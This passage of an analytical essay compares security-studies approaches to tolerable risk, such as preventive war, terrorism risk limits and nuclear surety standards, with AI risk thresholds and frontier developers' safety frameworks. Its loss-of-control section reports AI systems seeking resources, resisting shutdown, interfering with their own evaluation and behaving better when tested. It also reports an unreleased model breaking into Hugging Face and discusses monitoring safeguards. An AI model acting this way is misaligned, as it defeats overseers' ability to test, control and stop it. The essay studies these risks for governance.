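| Value of fighting now | 150 | 150 |

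With the smaller shift, the two states can find a deal that both prefer to war. With the larger one, the declining state does better by fighting, even if its rival would hand over everything in the first decade.

Levy expects a stronger motive for war when a shift in power is large and when leaders think it will last. Speed matters because a rapid shift leaves less time to find allies or build up arms. Leaders may also take the speed as a sign of how far the rival will rise. Limited shifts are most likely to provoke an attack when they take the rival over an important threshold, above all the acquisition of nuclear weapons. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007. But in the mid-1930s Britain expected Germany's gains in power to be temporary, which Levy considers critical to its decision to appease Germany.

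He adds that leaders consider the rival's likely intentions, how much harm a war would do and how it would probably end. If the rival could rebuild its weapons within a few years, bombing them might gain too little time to be worth the risk. Bismarck compared preventive war to "suicide for fear of death". Elected leaders may also wait because a war would hurt them politically, while the harm from delay could fall on their successors.

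Information also affects whether a shift in power leads to war. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts come from decisions to invest in weapons rather than from economic growth that would have happened anyway. If everyone can see such an investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace prevails. If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rivals find out. The rivals know this, so they may attack without conclusive evidence. Inspections can therefore make a rival easier to tolerate even if they remove none of its existing weapons.

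A state can also learn about its rival's aims. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that contains a rising one by limited means short of war. This leaves a hostile rival with less to gain from pretending to be friendly, so cooperative behaviour becomes better evidence of good intentions. Even if the shift in power is large, preventive war is rational in this model only when the declining state knows that its rival's goals conflict with its own. Real leaders may be less patient. Levy cites psychological evidence that people take greater risks when facing losses, which would make war more tempting to a state in decline.

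### China's bomb and Iraq's missing weapons

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964, after American leaders had worried about the prospect for years. President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing the Chinese programme or sending covert raiders against it, and American officials discussed preventive action with senior Taiwanese officials, according to the National Security Archive (2001). *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, by the Archive's analysts Burr and Richelson, describes a huge intelligence effort to follow China's progress.

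China met several of the conditions for a preventive war. It was a hostile state about to acquire nuclear weapons, and there was little reason to think it would later give them up. The United States nevertheless decided to live with a nuclear-armed China. According to the National Security Archive, State Department analysts judged in October 1963 that nuclear weapons would have "direct military value" to China as a deterrent against attack on its own territory. *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (The Diplomat, 2017) discusses a study in which the department's analysts argued that even intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" between the two countries. They expected much the same problems as before, such as border wars and Chinese support for revolutions, and recommended no change in policy.

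American leaders used popular fears of an Iraqi nuclear capability as a main rationale for war in 2003, as Levy notes. Iraq had no nuclear weapon and was much weaker than China had been, so it should have been easier to tolerate if capability and deterrence had been the only criteria. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear programme.

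Several differences may explain the decision. American leaders expected a quick and easy victory in Iraq, whereas a strike on China could have led to a much larger war. Iraq had previously concealed weapons programmes, and Debs and Monteiro would expect an attack based on weak evidence in such a case. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials also feared that Iraq would pass weapons to terrorists whom threats of retaliation could not deter.

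The contrast between the two cases suggests that governments judge a threat partly by how easily they can remove it, though two cases cannot prove this and leaders' public reasons may not be their real ones. Cost also matters under ALARP, but there the company that creates the risk pays to reduce it. In a preventive war, much of the harm falls on people in the country under attack, even if the threat turns out to be imaginary.

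### Who calls a threat existential

The American government also had to persuade Congress and the public that Iraq was an exceptional danger. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave a general account of this process, which they called securitisation, in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Someone with authority declares that something people value, such as the state, faces a threat to its existence, and asks for emergency measures that break the normal rules, such as detention without trial. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue moves out of ordinary politics, in which people bargain and weigh trade-offs. On this account, calling something an existential threat is a political act, whether or not the danger is real. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics where possible.

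Baldwin writes that navies that want frigates, educators who want scholarships and environmentalists who want pollution controls are all likely to present their causes as matters of national security. He objects to making urgency part of the meaning of security, because this decides in advance how important security is compared with other goals.

Welch, in *Security*, disputes much of the theory. He argues that a threat need not be existential, that security exists independently of anyone's rhetoric, and that people can be objectively wrong about whether something is in danger. The case of Iraq seems to support him, since many people believed it had weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. But Buzan and his colleagues identified a problem that better estimates of danger would not solve. Once a government has told the public that a threat is existential, its officials will find it hard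 to say that some level of the threat is tolerable, even if the evidence supports saying so.

### One per cent or one in a million

After the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney set a very strict standard for terrorism. According to Ron Suskind's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006), Cheney held that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to respond as if it were certain.

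This makes some sense, because even a 1% chance of a nuclear explosion in a city is an enormous risk. If the explosion would kill 100,000 people, a 1% chance means 1,000 expected deaths. Treating the chance as a certainty raises this to 100,000 and could justify a response 100 times as costly. The response may also carry a small chance of disaster. A government might see a 1% chance that invading a country would start a nuclear war, and a 1% chance that leaving it alone would. If it treated both as certain, it would have no way to choose between them.

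Mueller and Stewart took nearly the opposite approach and judged terrorism by the limits that regulators use for other hazards. They treated a yearly risk of death as acceptable if it was below 1 in 1 million or 1 in 2 million, and as unacceptable if it was above 1 in 10,000 or perhaps 1 in 100,000. They then used a database of attacks since 1970 to calculate the average yearly risk of death from terrorism, and updated the results in *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (2014).

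| Place | Yearly risk, 1970–2007 | Yearly risk, 1970–2012 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 4 million |
| Great Britain | 1 in 5.2 million | 1 in 5.9 million |
| Australia, including Australians killed in Bali | 1 in 7.1 million | 1 in 8 million |
| Northern Ireland | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 49,000 |

The American figure for the earlier period is based on 3,292 deaths in 38 years, nearly all of them from the September 11 attacks and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. Mueller and Stewart concluded that the risk in the United States was acceptable. For it to reach even 1 in 100,000, deaths would have to rise 35-fold, the equivalent of an attack as deadly as September 11 at least once a year. The risk in Northern Ireland was far higher, above 1 in 100,000, but still in the range HSE would call tolerable.

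By 2009 the United States was spending about $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the 2001 attacks. Mueller and Stewart assumed, generously in their view, that this extra money removed 45% of the risk from terrorism. They calculated that it would be worth its cost only if terrorists would otherwise carry out 1,667 successful attacks a year, or more than four a day, on the scale of the one that failed in Times Square in 2010. Each would cause about $100 million of damage.

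### Whether the limits fit a deliberate enemy

Terrorists can look for the weakest point in a plant, so past deaths are a poorer guide to future ones for terrorism than for accidents such as a valve failure. Mueller and Stewart accept that the future may differ from the past, but they think anyone who expects far worse attacks should explain why terrorists would suddenly become more capable. They saw no sign of such a change in the West.

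The number of deaths may also be low because of the spending. The figures measure only the risk that remains with safeguards in place, not how many people would die without them. Mueller and Stewart estimated that the plots American authorities claimed to have foiled between 2001 and 2007 would have killed about 1,500 people if they had all succeeded, or 250 a year. Adding these to the long-run average of 87 deaths a year gives a risk of roughly 1 in 900,000, which is slightly above the level HSE calls broadly acceptable and far below HSE's upper limit. But the estimate leaves out attacks that nobody plotted because security was tight.

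People also fear terrorism much more than they fear bathtubs, in which about 320 Americans drowned in 2003. Mueller and Stewart think officials should spend according to likely harm, because money spent on a small risk could save more lives elsewhere. Security measures can even cause deaths. In their earlier paper, they cite an estimate that airport delays caused 400 or more extra road deaths a year by leading people to drive instead of fly.

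Fear is still a real harm, and analysts can put a price on it. A study for the US Department of Homeland Security valued preventing a death at about $7 million and suggested that the figure might be double for risks that people dread and cannot control. Even at $14 million per life, Mueller and Stewart calculate that American counterterrorism spending would have to prevent more than 6,000 deaths a year to be worth its cost.

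Rare but enormous attacks are harder to assess. No terrorist has ever exploded a nuclear weapon, so the database contains no deaths from one. Mueller and Stewart concede that the spending might be worthwhile if it routinely prevented a nuclear attack on a crowded city, though they would rather spend money on tracking nuclear material. If such an attack would cost $5 trillion and the extra $75 billion a year removed 45% of the risk, the spending would pay for itself once the yearly chance of an attack exceeded about 1 in 30. If the loss were ten times as large, a chance of 1 in 300 would be enough. Nobody can estimate these chances from past attacks, and a limit on individual risk doesn't account for how many people die at once.

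Security studies provides criteria for judging an opponent and procedures for comparing policies, but no numerical limits, so Mueller and Stewart borrowed theirs from safety regulators. Researchers have good reasons not to name a figure, since intent is difficult to express as a probability and an opponent who knew the limit could stay just below it. Governments do not always follow the procedures. In 2010 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that it had found no risk analysis methods at the Department of Homeland Security adequate to support its decisions on terrorism, as Mueller and Stewart note. The same committee considered the department's models for natural hazards "near state of the art".

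## What changes when the danger does not come from a rival state?

When American officials decided to live with a nuclear-armed China, they knew which government would control the weapons. They could study how it had behaved in earlier crises, and they could negotiate, threaten retaliation or bomb its nuclear sites. Most judgements about hostile states depend on having an identifiable actor, some way to assess its intentions, and the ability to deter it, bargain with it or attack it. The main dangers of advanced AI are misuse, accidents and loss of control, and each removes a different part of the basis for such judgements.

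### Misuse by individuals and small groups

People who misuse AI may intend as much harm as a hostile state, but there are many more of them and they are harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that analysts can no longer assume that their adversaries are a few rational states, because even unsophisticated groups can now use tools that only well-funded institutions once had.

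Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* collects essays by participants in an unofficial dialogue between American and Chinese specialists. One of them, Kyle Chan, says using a frontier model costs several hundred dollars. He warns that a small group could run hundreds of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) to search a company's network for weaknesses, or get expert-level help with a biological weapon. Another, Michael O'Hanlon, notes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make traditional weapons easier to control. American intelligence agencies followed China's progress towards a bomb for years, but they might never notice one person misusing AI on a laptop.

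A government can retaliate only against an attacker it can identify. The Federation of American Scientists points out that some states already hide behind contractors and volunteer hackers. A small group could also disguise its attack as the work of a state. Chan wants an emergency line between Washington and Beijing partly for this reason. Without one, a few individuals could start a conflict between two governments that had deterred each other.

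Deterrence also works less well when there are many possible attackers. To deter a state, a government has to persuade one group of leaders. Suppose 500 million people use a model, and one in 10 million of them would use it to start an epidemic if they could. That is 50 people. If fear of prison deters 45 of them, and the other five each try 20 times to get past the model's safeguards, they make 100 attempts. If the safeguards stop 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. To bring that chance below 1%, the safeguards would have to fail less than about once in 10,000 attempts. Safeguards that stop 99% of attempts may therefore not be enough, although getting past them would not give anyone a working weapon.

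A government also cannot bargain with or arrest people it has not found, but it can make their work harder. O'Hanlon suggests screening anyone who wants to use advanced tools for making DNA, and Chan proposes common American and Chinese rules for models, so that attackers cannot choose the country with weaker rules. Qi Haotian, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings essays, adds that AI tools for biological design are most dangerous where laboratory oversight is weak and materials cross borders easily. If he is right, the risk from the same model could be tolerable in one country but not in another.

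### Accidents

In an accident, there is no hostile intent to assess and nobody to deter. Past accidents are also a better guide to the future than past attacks, because attackers can change their tactics.

Even so, engineers cannot always learn enough from them. The Federation of American Scientists draws on normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984. Perrow argued that people should expect accidents in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and whose failures spread faster than operators can diagnose them. Several small faults can combine into a disaster even when no one is negligent. Automated trading programs have already caused sudden swings in financial markets by reacting to one another.

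A rival school studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, and found that some organisations run dangerous systems safely for long periods. Their staff look for small failures, learn from them, and can stop the work when something seems wrong. The Federation doubts that this approach will transfer easily to AI. Many organisations with different standards may use the same model, it may act too quickly for anyone to intervene, and even its developers may not understand why it produced a given result. If Perrow's theory fits some uses of AI, better design will not remove the risk, and society will have to decide whether to tolerate the risk that remains.

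### A limit for America's own nuclear weapons

The United States has set a numerical limit for one kind of security accident that can happen without an enemy, the accidental explosion of its own nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, gives the limits that every design must meet.

| Situation | Highest permitted chance of a premature nuclear explosion |
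|---|---|
| Normal storage, transport and handling | 1 in 1 billion over the weapon's lifetime |
| An accident or other abnormal event, such as a plane crash, fire or lightning strike | 1 in 1 million per event |

These limits apply before the weapon receives the signals that enable it to detonate. For safety purposes, the department counts any nuclear explosion more powerful than four pounds of TNT, so the standard specifies severity as well as likelihood.

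Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, traces the limits to two crashes. In January 1966 an American bomber carrying four nuclear weapons collided with its refuelling plane over Palomares in Spain. In January 1968 another bomber carrying four weapons crashed near Thule in Greenland. Neither crash caused a nuclear explosion, but both spread radioactive material beyond the bases. In March 1968 Carl Walske, chair of the committee linking the armed forces with the Atomic Energy Commission, sent the commission the new limits in a letter.

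The overall risk depends on the number of weapons and how often they are in accidents. If 5,000 weapons each just met the first limit, the chance that any of them would explode in normal conditions during their lifetimes would be about 1 in 200,000. The second limit applies to each accident. Wolfgang counts 32 American nuclear weapon accidents, most of which happened before the limit existed. If each had involved a single weapon that just met the second limit, the chance of at least one nuclear explosion would have been about 1 in 31,000. The military could also reduce the risk by having fewer accidents. According to Wolfgang, it stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the day after the Thule crash.

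Nobody can test a bomb in a million plane crashes. Wolfgang, an engineer at one of the American weapons laboratories, writes that a failure rate of one in a million is almost impossible to verify, because the tests would use up far more parts than the weapons themselves need. Designers therefore put two safety switches in series, each with a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000. If the switches fail independently, the chance that both fail is

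1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

If a shared flaw had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling both switches, the combined risk would be about 1 in 9,900, roughly a hundred times the limit. To avoid this, designers typically give the switches different signal patterns. They also include a part that breaks early in a fire or crash and leaves the weapon unable to detonate. An AI developer who relies on several safeguards faces the same problem, since one trick might defeat them all.

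The department handles intruders differently. Its security standard requires the weapons' guards to "deny unauthorized access" and, if that fails, to regain control immediately. The standard sets no permitted probability of theft, and exercises between opposing forces test whether the guards can meet it. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, also leaves security out of its numerical framework. These examples suggest that a numerical limit for AI will be easier to defend for accidents than for misuse.

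### Threats to defeat and risks to govern

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether dangers without an enemy are a matter of security. Richard Ullman's "Redefining Security" (1983) argued that they are. His definition of a threat to national security, quoted by Florini and Simmons in *New Security Thinking* (1998), covers any action or sequence of events that threatens "drastically and over a relatively brief span of time" to make life worse for a country's inhabitants. It also covers anything that threatens to narrow significantly the choices open to the government or to private people and organisations.

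Ullman used the word "threat" more broadly than analysts who require intent, and included dangers such as resource shortages and pressure to migrate. Under his definition, an epidemic that began with an accident in an AI-assisted laboratory would count. A slow loss of jobs to AI might not meet the first part of his definition, which requires sudden harm. A government's dependence on AI systems it could not replace might meet the second part, because it would leave the government with fewer choices.

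By 1995 Ullman had changed his mind. He now thought it caused only confusion to call something a national security problem if "a state's organs of violence" were unlikely to be part of the solution. By this test, a terrorist plot that uses AI is a security problem, while a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice is not, however many people it harms. The later view seems more useful for AI because it focuses on who can act on each danger. Loss of control is harder to classify, because soldiers might be able to cut the power to a data centre, but engineers would have to do most of the prevention long before that.

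*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) offers a way to describe such dangers without stretching the idea of a threat. Buzan and his colleagues had studied how leaders present an issue as an existential threat. Corry argues that leaders can instead present it as a risk, which leads to a different kind of politics. Treating an issue as a threat means dealing with the direct cause of harm, while treating it as a risk means trying to "govern the conditions of possibility for harm" (Corry, quoted in Morsut and Engen, 2023, *Interfacing risk logic, riskification, and risk governance*).

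Corry describes ways of handling an issue, so officials can apply either approach, or both, to the same danger. *Fortifying Digital Europe* (Lingevičius, 2025), a study of the European Union's AI policy, compares the two approaches. The table applies the comparison to a biological weapon that someone might make with AI's help.

| | A threat to defeat | A risk to govern |
|---|---|---|
| What officials look for | A group that is planning an attack | Anything that would make an attack possible, such as unscreened orders for DNA |
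| Time scale | Days or weeks | Years |
| Response | Raids and arrests, perhaps under emergency powers | Permanent rules for laboratories, DNA suppliers and AI developers |
| Aim | To stop this group | To make any such attack less likely and less harmful |

Officials can do everything in the right-hand column without knowing who the attacker is, and much of it would also help to prevent a laboratory accident. The Federation of American Scientists makes a similar point with a formula that security agencies often use:

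risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

If better screening halved society's vulnerability and a vaccine stockpile halved the consequences, the risk would fall by three-quarters, whoever the attacker was. The Federation warns against taking the formula literally, because the factors affect one another. For example, an attacker who could no longer buy DNA might switch to a cyberattack.

Rules that govern the conditions for harm are milder than emergency powers, but they are permanent, and they also burden researchers who mean no harm. Officials must choose which risks to govern, and Lingevičius treats that choice as political, noting that the EU's AI policy leaves out military uses. The work also has no natural end, because police can break up a terrorist cell but no one can eliminate the possibility of an accident. Someone therefore has to set a tolerable risk threshold to define how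 much reduction is enough.

### An AI system with aims of its own

Loss of control is harder to classify than misuse or accidents, because the system itself might be the actor. Some researchers expect that AI systems with very different goals would adopt similar intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. For instance, an AI system managing an investment fund could earn more by staying switched on and controlling more money, even if nobody had told it to seek either. The Federation of American Scientists reports that, in controlled experiments, some models with broad goals have interfered with their own evaluation or resisted shutdown.

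Critics reply that many of these experiments used artificial settings and the instructions may have encouraged the behaviour. The experiments show that models can act this way under specific conditions, but they are weak evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary use. Evidence from outside such experiments is beginning to appear, and Anthropic cited recent incidents when it raised its rating of misalignment risk in 2026.

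A system like this is a hazard, because a hazard needs no intent. Whether it is also a threat depends on what counts as intent. The Federation describes a dispute between people who regard AI as a normal technology and expect humans to remain the only actors, and people who expect some systems to become actors too. Someone in the first group could say that a program has no intentions because it wants nothing.

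Regulators do not need to settle that question. Whether or not it had a mind, an AI system that chose its actions to get round a safeguard would pose a risk as hard to quantify as that from the human adversaries whom ONR leaves out of its risk figures. The Federation notes that some models can recognise when someone is testing them. Unlike a gas boiler, such a model might behave more safely during an inspection than in normal use. When setting a limit, it makes sense to treat a system that adapts to its safeguards as both a hazard and a threat.

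A company that builds a hazardous system has a duty to reduce the risk, and it cannot blame the system as a government might blame a foreign enemy. The system may also act like a threat, so testers should look for the worst it could do, because its average behaviour may be misleading. A hostile state has its army and its aims before anyone defends against it, but poor oversight of AI could help create the adversary, which is why the Federation thinks threat and vulnerability may be hard to separate.

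Deterrence gives little reason to tolerate a dangerous AI system. Nobody can be sure what the system would treat as a loss, and the threat of shutdown might give it a reason to hide what it was doing. Bargaining is also weak, because an AI system whose abilities were growing quickly would have the same commitment problem as a rising state, and it would have no record of keeping or breaking treaties.

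On the other hand, AI is much easier to remove than a hostile state. The United States could not have destroyed China's nuclear programme without risking a large war, but a developer can decline to release a model, or switch it off, without killing anyone. If governments tolerate dangerous rivals partly because removing them would do so much harm, they have less reason to tolerate an equally dangerous AI system. Removing the system becomes harder once hospitals, banks and armies depend on it, and impossible if copies run where the operators cannot reach them. A limit for loss of control should therefore cover the chance that operators become unable to stop the system, as well as the harm it might then do. People who doubt that AI will have aims of its own should find this precaution fairly easy to accept, since a reliable way to stop a system also helps in an ordinary accident.

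### Rivalry and the race to build AI

A critic could object that rival states still matter, because states compete to build these systems. If one country holds back a dangerous model, another may release a similar one, so caution can put a country at a strategic disadvantage. The Federation of American Scientists thinks that geopolitical competition, like commercial pressure, weakens the incentive to slow down or to invest in reducing shared risks.

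*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes rivalry between states central to managing the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it first might dominate the others or lose control of it, and its rivals would have reason to fear both. They could respond by sabotaging the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and think it could deter any state from a reckless bid for dominance. They also want to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists.

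Nobody may be able to deter a superintelligent system, but rivals might still deter a government from building one. However, this argument closely resembles the case for preventive war. Debs and Monteiro's point about hidden weapons programmes also applies, because satellites can detect a large data centre but not a better training method.

The Federation of American Scientists adds that outsiders cannot easily verify what an AI system can do, so in a crisis, beliefs about a rival's system may matter more than its actual performance. A government might attack a harmless project, much as the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. It might also struggle to judge when a project had become intolerable, because AI may improve in small steps with no equivalent of a first nuclear test. Sabotage between states also does not address the danger from a model that millions of people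 already use.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China, along with speculative existential risks, to justify looser limits than safety engineers have long applied to defence systems and critical infrastructure. They call part of this "safety revisionism", in which AI developers borrow established terms, such as "safety case" (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use), and give them weaker meanings. They think this would damage national security as well as safety, because adversaries could exploit unreliable models inside military systems. The harm could also spread to civilian life, since military safety standards can set precedents for civilian ones.

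They point out that Chauncey Starr worked on the atomic bomb and developed his methods during the nuclear arms race, yet his approach to risk differed greatly from the arms-race reasoning they see today. The limits on accidental nuclear explosions perhaps support their argument better, because the United States adopted them in 1968, during the Cold War, for the weapons it relied on to deter the Soviet Union.

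The same history shows that rivalry does affect safety. The United States kept armed bombers in the air until the second of two serious crashes. The Department of Defense also says that designers weigh some safety features against a weapon's performance. One type of explosive is much less likely to go off in an accident, but it is heavier and bulkier, so some warheads don't use it. Designers can make such choices for military reasons, but every warhead must still meet the numerical limits.

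Khlaaf and West acknowledge that no society has agreed on a risk threshold for AI, so nobody can measure how far a threshold has fallen. They can only compare current practice with limits for older technologies. They also describe AI as a tool for automation or for supporting decisions, which fits the systems armies use today better than the superintelligence that worries Hendrycks and his co-authors. Someone can share that worry about a rival's superintelligence project and still insist on strict limits at home.

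The hardest disagreement is about the top of HSE's scale, where no ordinary benefit justifies the risk. Supporters of a race can argue that avoiding domination by a hostile power is an extraordinary benefit, and HSE accepts that people may tolerate different risks in war than in peace. A government that relied on this argument would need good evidence that its rival was close to a dangerous system and that moving faster would make its own people safer. If both countries relied on it without good evidence, each could loosen its limits in response to a danger that the other did not pose.

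## What limits have AI developers and governments set so far?

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta, China's Zhipu and France's Mistral. Each company agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The companies also agreed to explain how they had chosen the thresholds, and to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

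The promise was voluntary, and its text set no threshold. A company could define its thresholds by what a model can do, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model, so it could keep the promise without naming a probability of harm. Most companies chose capability thresholds because they find a model's abilities easier to test than a level of risk.

Some of the original sixteen signatories never published a framework, or took a long time to do so. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American research group that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. Two of these, Magic and NVIDIA, were not original signatories, so the comparison omits six of the sixteen, including Mistral and Zhipu.

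### What the companies' frameworks rule out

Four leading developers have issued new documents in 2026. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, explains how the company meets its legal duties. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is the second version of a document first issued under a slightly different name. The table compares these four with xAI's Risk Management Framework from August 2025.

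| Company | Dangers covered | Wording of the limit | Numbers | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Attackers should not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm | For the speed and cost of automated research | A recommendation that the developer make a strong argument for safety |
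| OpenAI | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control | The remaining risk must be within "acceptable levels" | For severity: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion | No release without further safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | The same weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misalignment | The added likelihood of harm must be at "an acceptable level" | None for harm | A safety case and internal approval before release |
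| Meta | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | The model must not "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario | For one hacking ability: a month of expert work | Safeguards before release or, at the highest level, before further development |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | The model must pass tests of refusal and honesty | 1 in 20 and 1 in 2 | The model does not meet the criteria for release |

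None of the five sets a limit on the likelihood of harm, such as HSE's 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. The numbers they do give measure other things. Anthropic would consider its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if the pace of AI progress doubled and automation was a plausible cause. If the computing power and efficiency behind AI models would normally grow ninefold in a year, a doubled pace would mean growth of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic describes this capability much more exactly than any harm that might follow from it.

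xAI comes closest to a numerical limit on release. Its models should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests, such as questions about making biological weapons, and should lie in fewer than half the cases in an honesty test called MASK. Outsiders could check both figures if they had the tests. But the figures reveal little about danger. Someone who sent 100 restricted requests to a model just inside the limit could expect about five answers, and the limit does not depend on what he could do with them. A model that lied in 49% of the honesty tests would pass.

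The companies also disagree about how bad an outcome has to be to count, and OpenAI itself uses two definitions. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which describes the company's own approach to the most serious risks, defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would meet only the first definition. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats, and its threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind distinguishes "significant" from "severe" harm but gives no figure for either.

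Google DeepMind defines its critical level for cyberattacks in quantitative terms, as the point where a model gives enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. But the company does not say how much additional expected harm is too much, so two careful reviewers could accept the same estimate and still disagree about whether a model had reached the level. It acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

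OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It may therefore have a figure in mind when it calls a risk acceptable, but its framework does not give one.

Two of the frameworks contain a sensible rule for cases where the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. Meta assigns its highest rating to some models that create new catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity it cannot "adequately characterize or bound". Treating uncertainty as a reason for caution protects the public better than requiring proof of danger, especially when a company is testing an ability for the first time.

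Meta also has an unusual approach to loss of control. It thinks many of the eventual harms are impossible to foresee, so it looks for failures in two means of control, testing a model before release and monitoring it in use. For example, testing would fail if a model recognised a test and behaved better during it. This is a practical way to define the danger, but Meta does not state what probability of such a failure it would tolerate.

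### What happens at the threshold

Crossing a threshold rarely means that a company must stop. Google DeepMind uses an "alert threshold" to detect when a model is approaching a critical level, then analyses the risk and draws up a response plan. If the model reaches the critical level, staff prepare a safety case, and an internal body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before any public release. The body may consider factors such as how well the safeguards work, how many people will have access and how often people have tried to misuse similar models.

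Meta may release a model whose risk is rated "high" only after safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate or lower". If the risk is rated "critical", Meta may continue development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels. The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to release a model.

Anthropic's policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses a threshold make a strong argument that the model will not make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It expects to meet some of these recommendations but does not commit to following them unconditionally, partly because its competitors might not follow them. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the final decision.

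A threshold can change what a company does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the critical threshold, according to *Path to Astra*. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls for safeguards before release for a model rated "high", and during development as well for one rated "critical".

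One of the new safeguards is a monitoring system that checks every token (a word or piece of a word) a model processes and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. OpenAI has applied it since 7 August whenever Astra uses tools. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Under ALARP, a regulator would need an estimate of the harm the monitoring prevents to judge whether 20% is too little or too much.

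### Revisions since July 2026

Anthropic revised its policy on 8 July. The most important change concerned the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic intends to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found difficult to define. Under the revision, AI tools that dramatically speed up research would not cross the threshold if other causes slowed research by as much, leaving the overall pace of progress unchanged. Anthropic also narrowed the group that sees completely unredacted risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

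OpenAI announced a larger revision on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Besides the evidence about Astra, it cited an incident in which, during testing, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that the monitoring was not running on that model because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI said the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

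OpenAI has published parts of its new approach. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for each stage: isolated environments during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse after release. These changes extend the rules to earlier stages, which matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened before any release.

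OpenAI has also proposed that developers adopt a shared series of thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. One measure of progress would be perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves the exact threshold open. Even an exact perplexity figure would only limit ability, so someone would still have to work out how much danger that level of ability poses.

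Google DeepMind last revised its Frontier Safety Framework in April. It added "tracked" levels for harms that are significant but not severe, so its process now starts at lower levels of model ability. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls this an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

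### Low marks for risk tolerance

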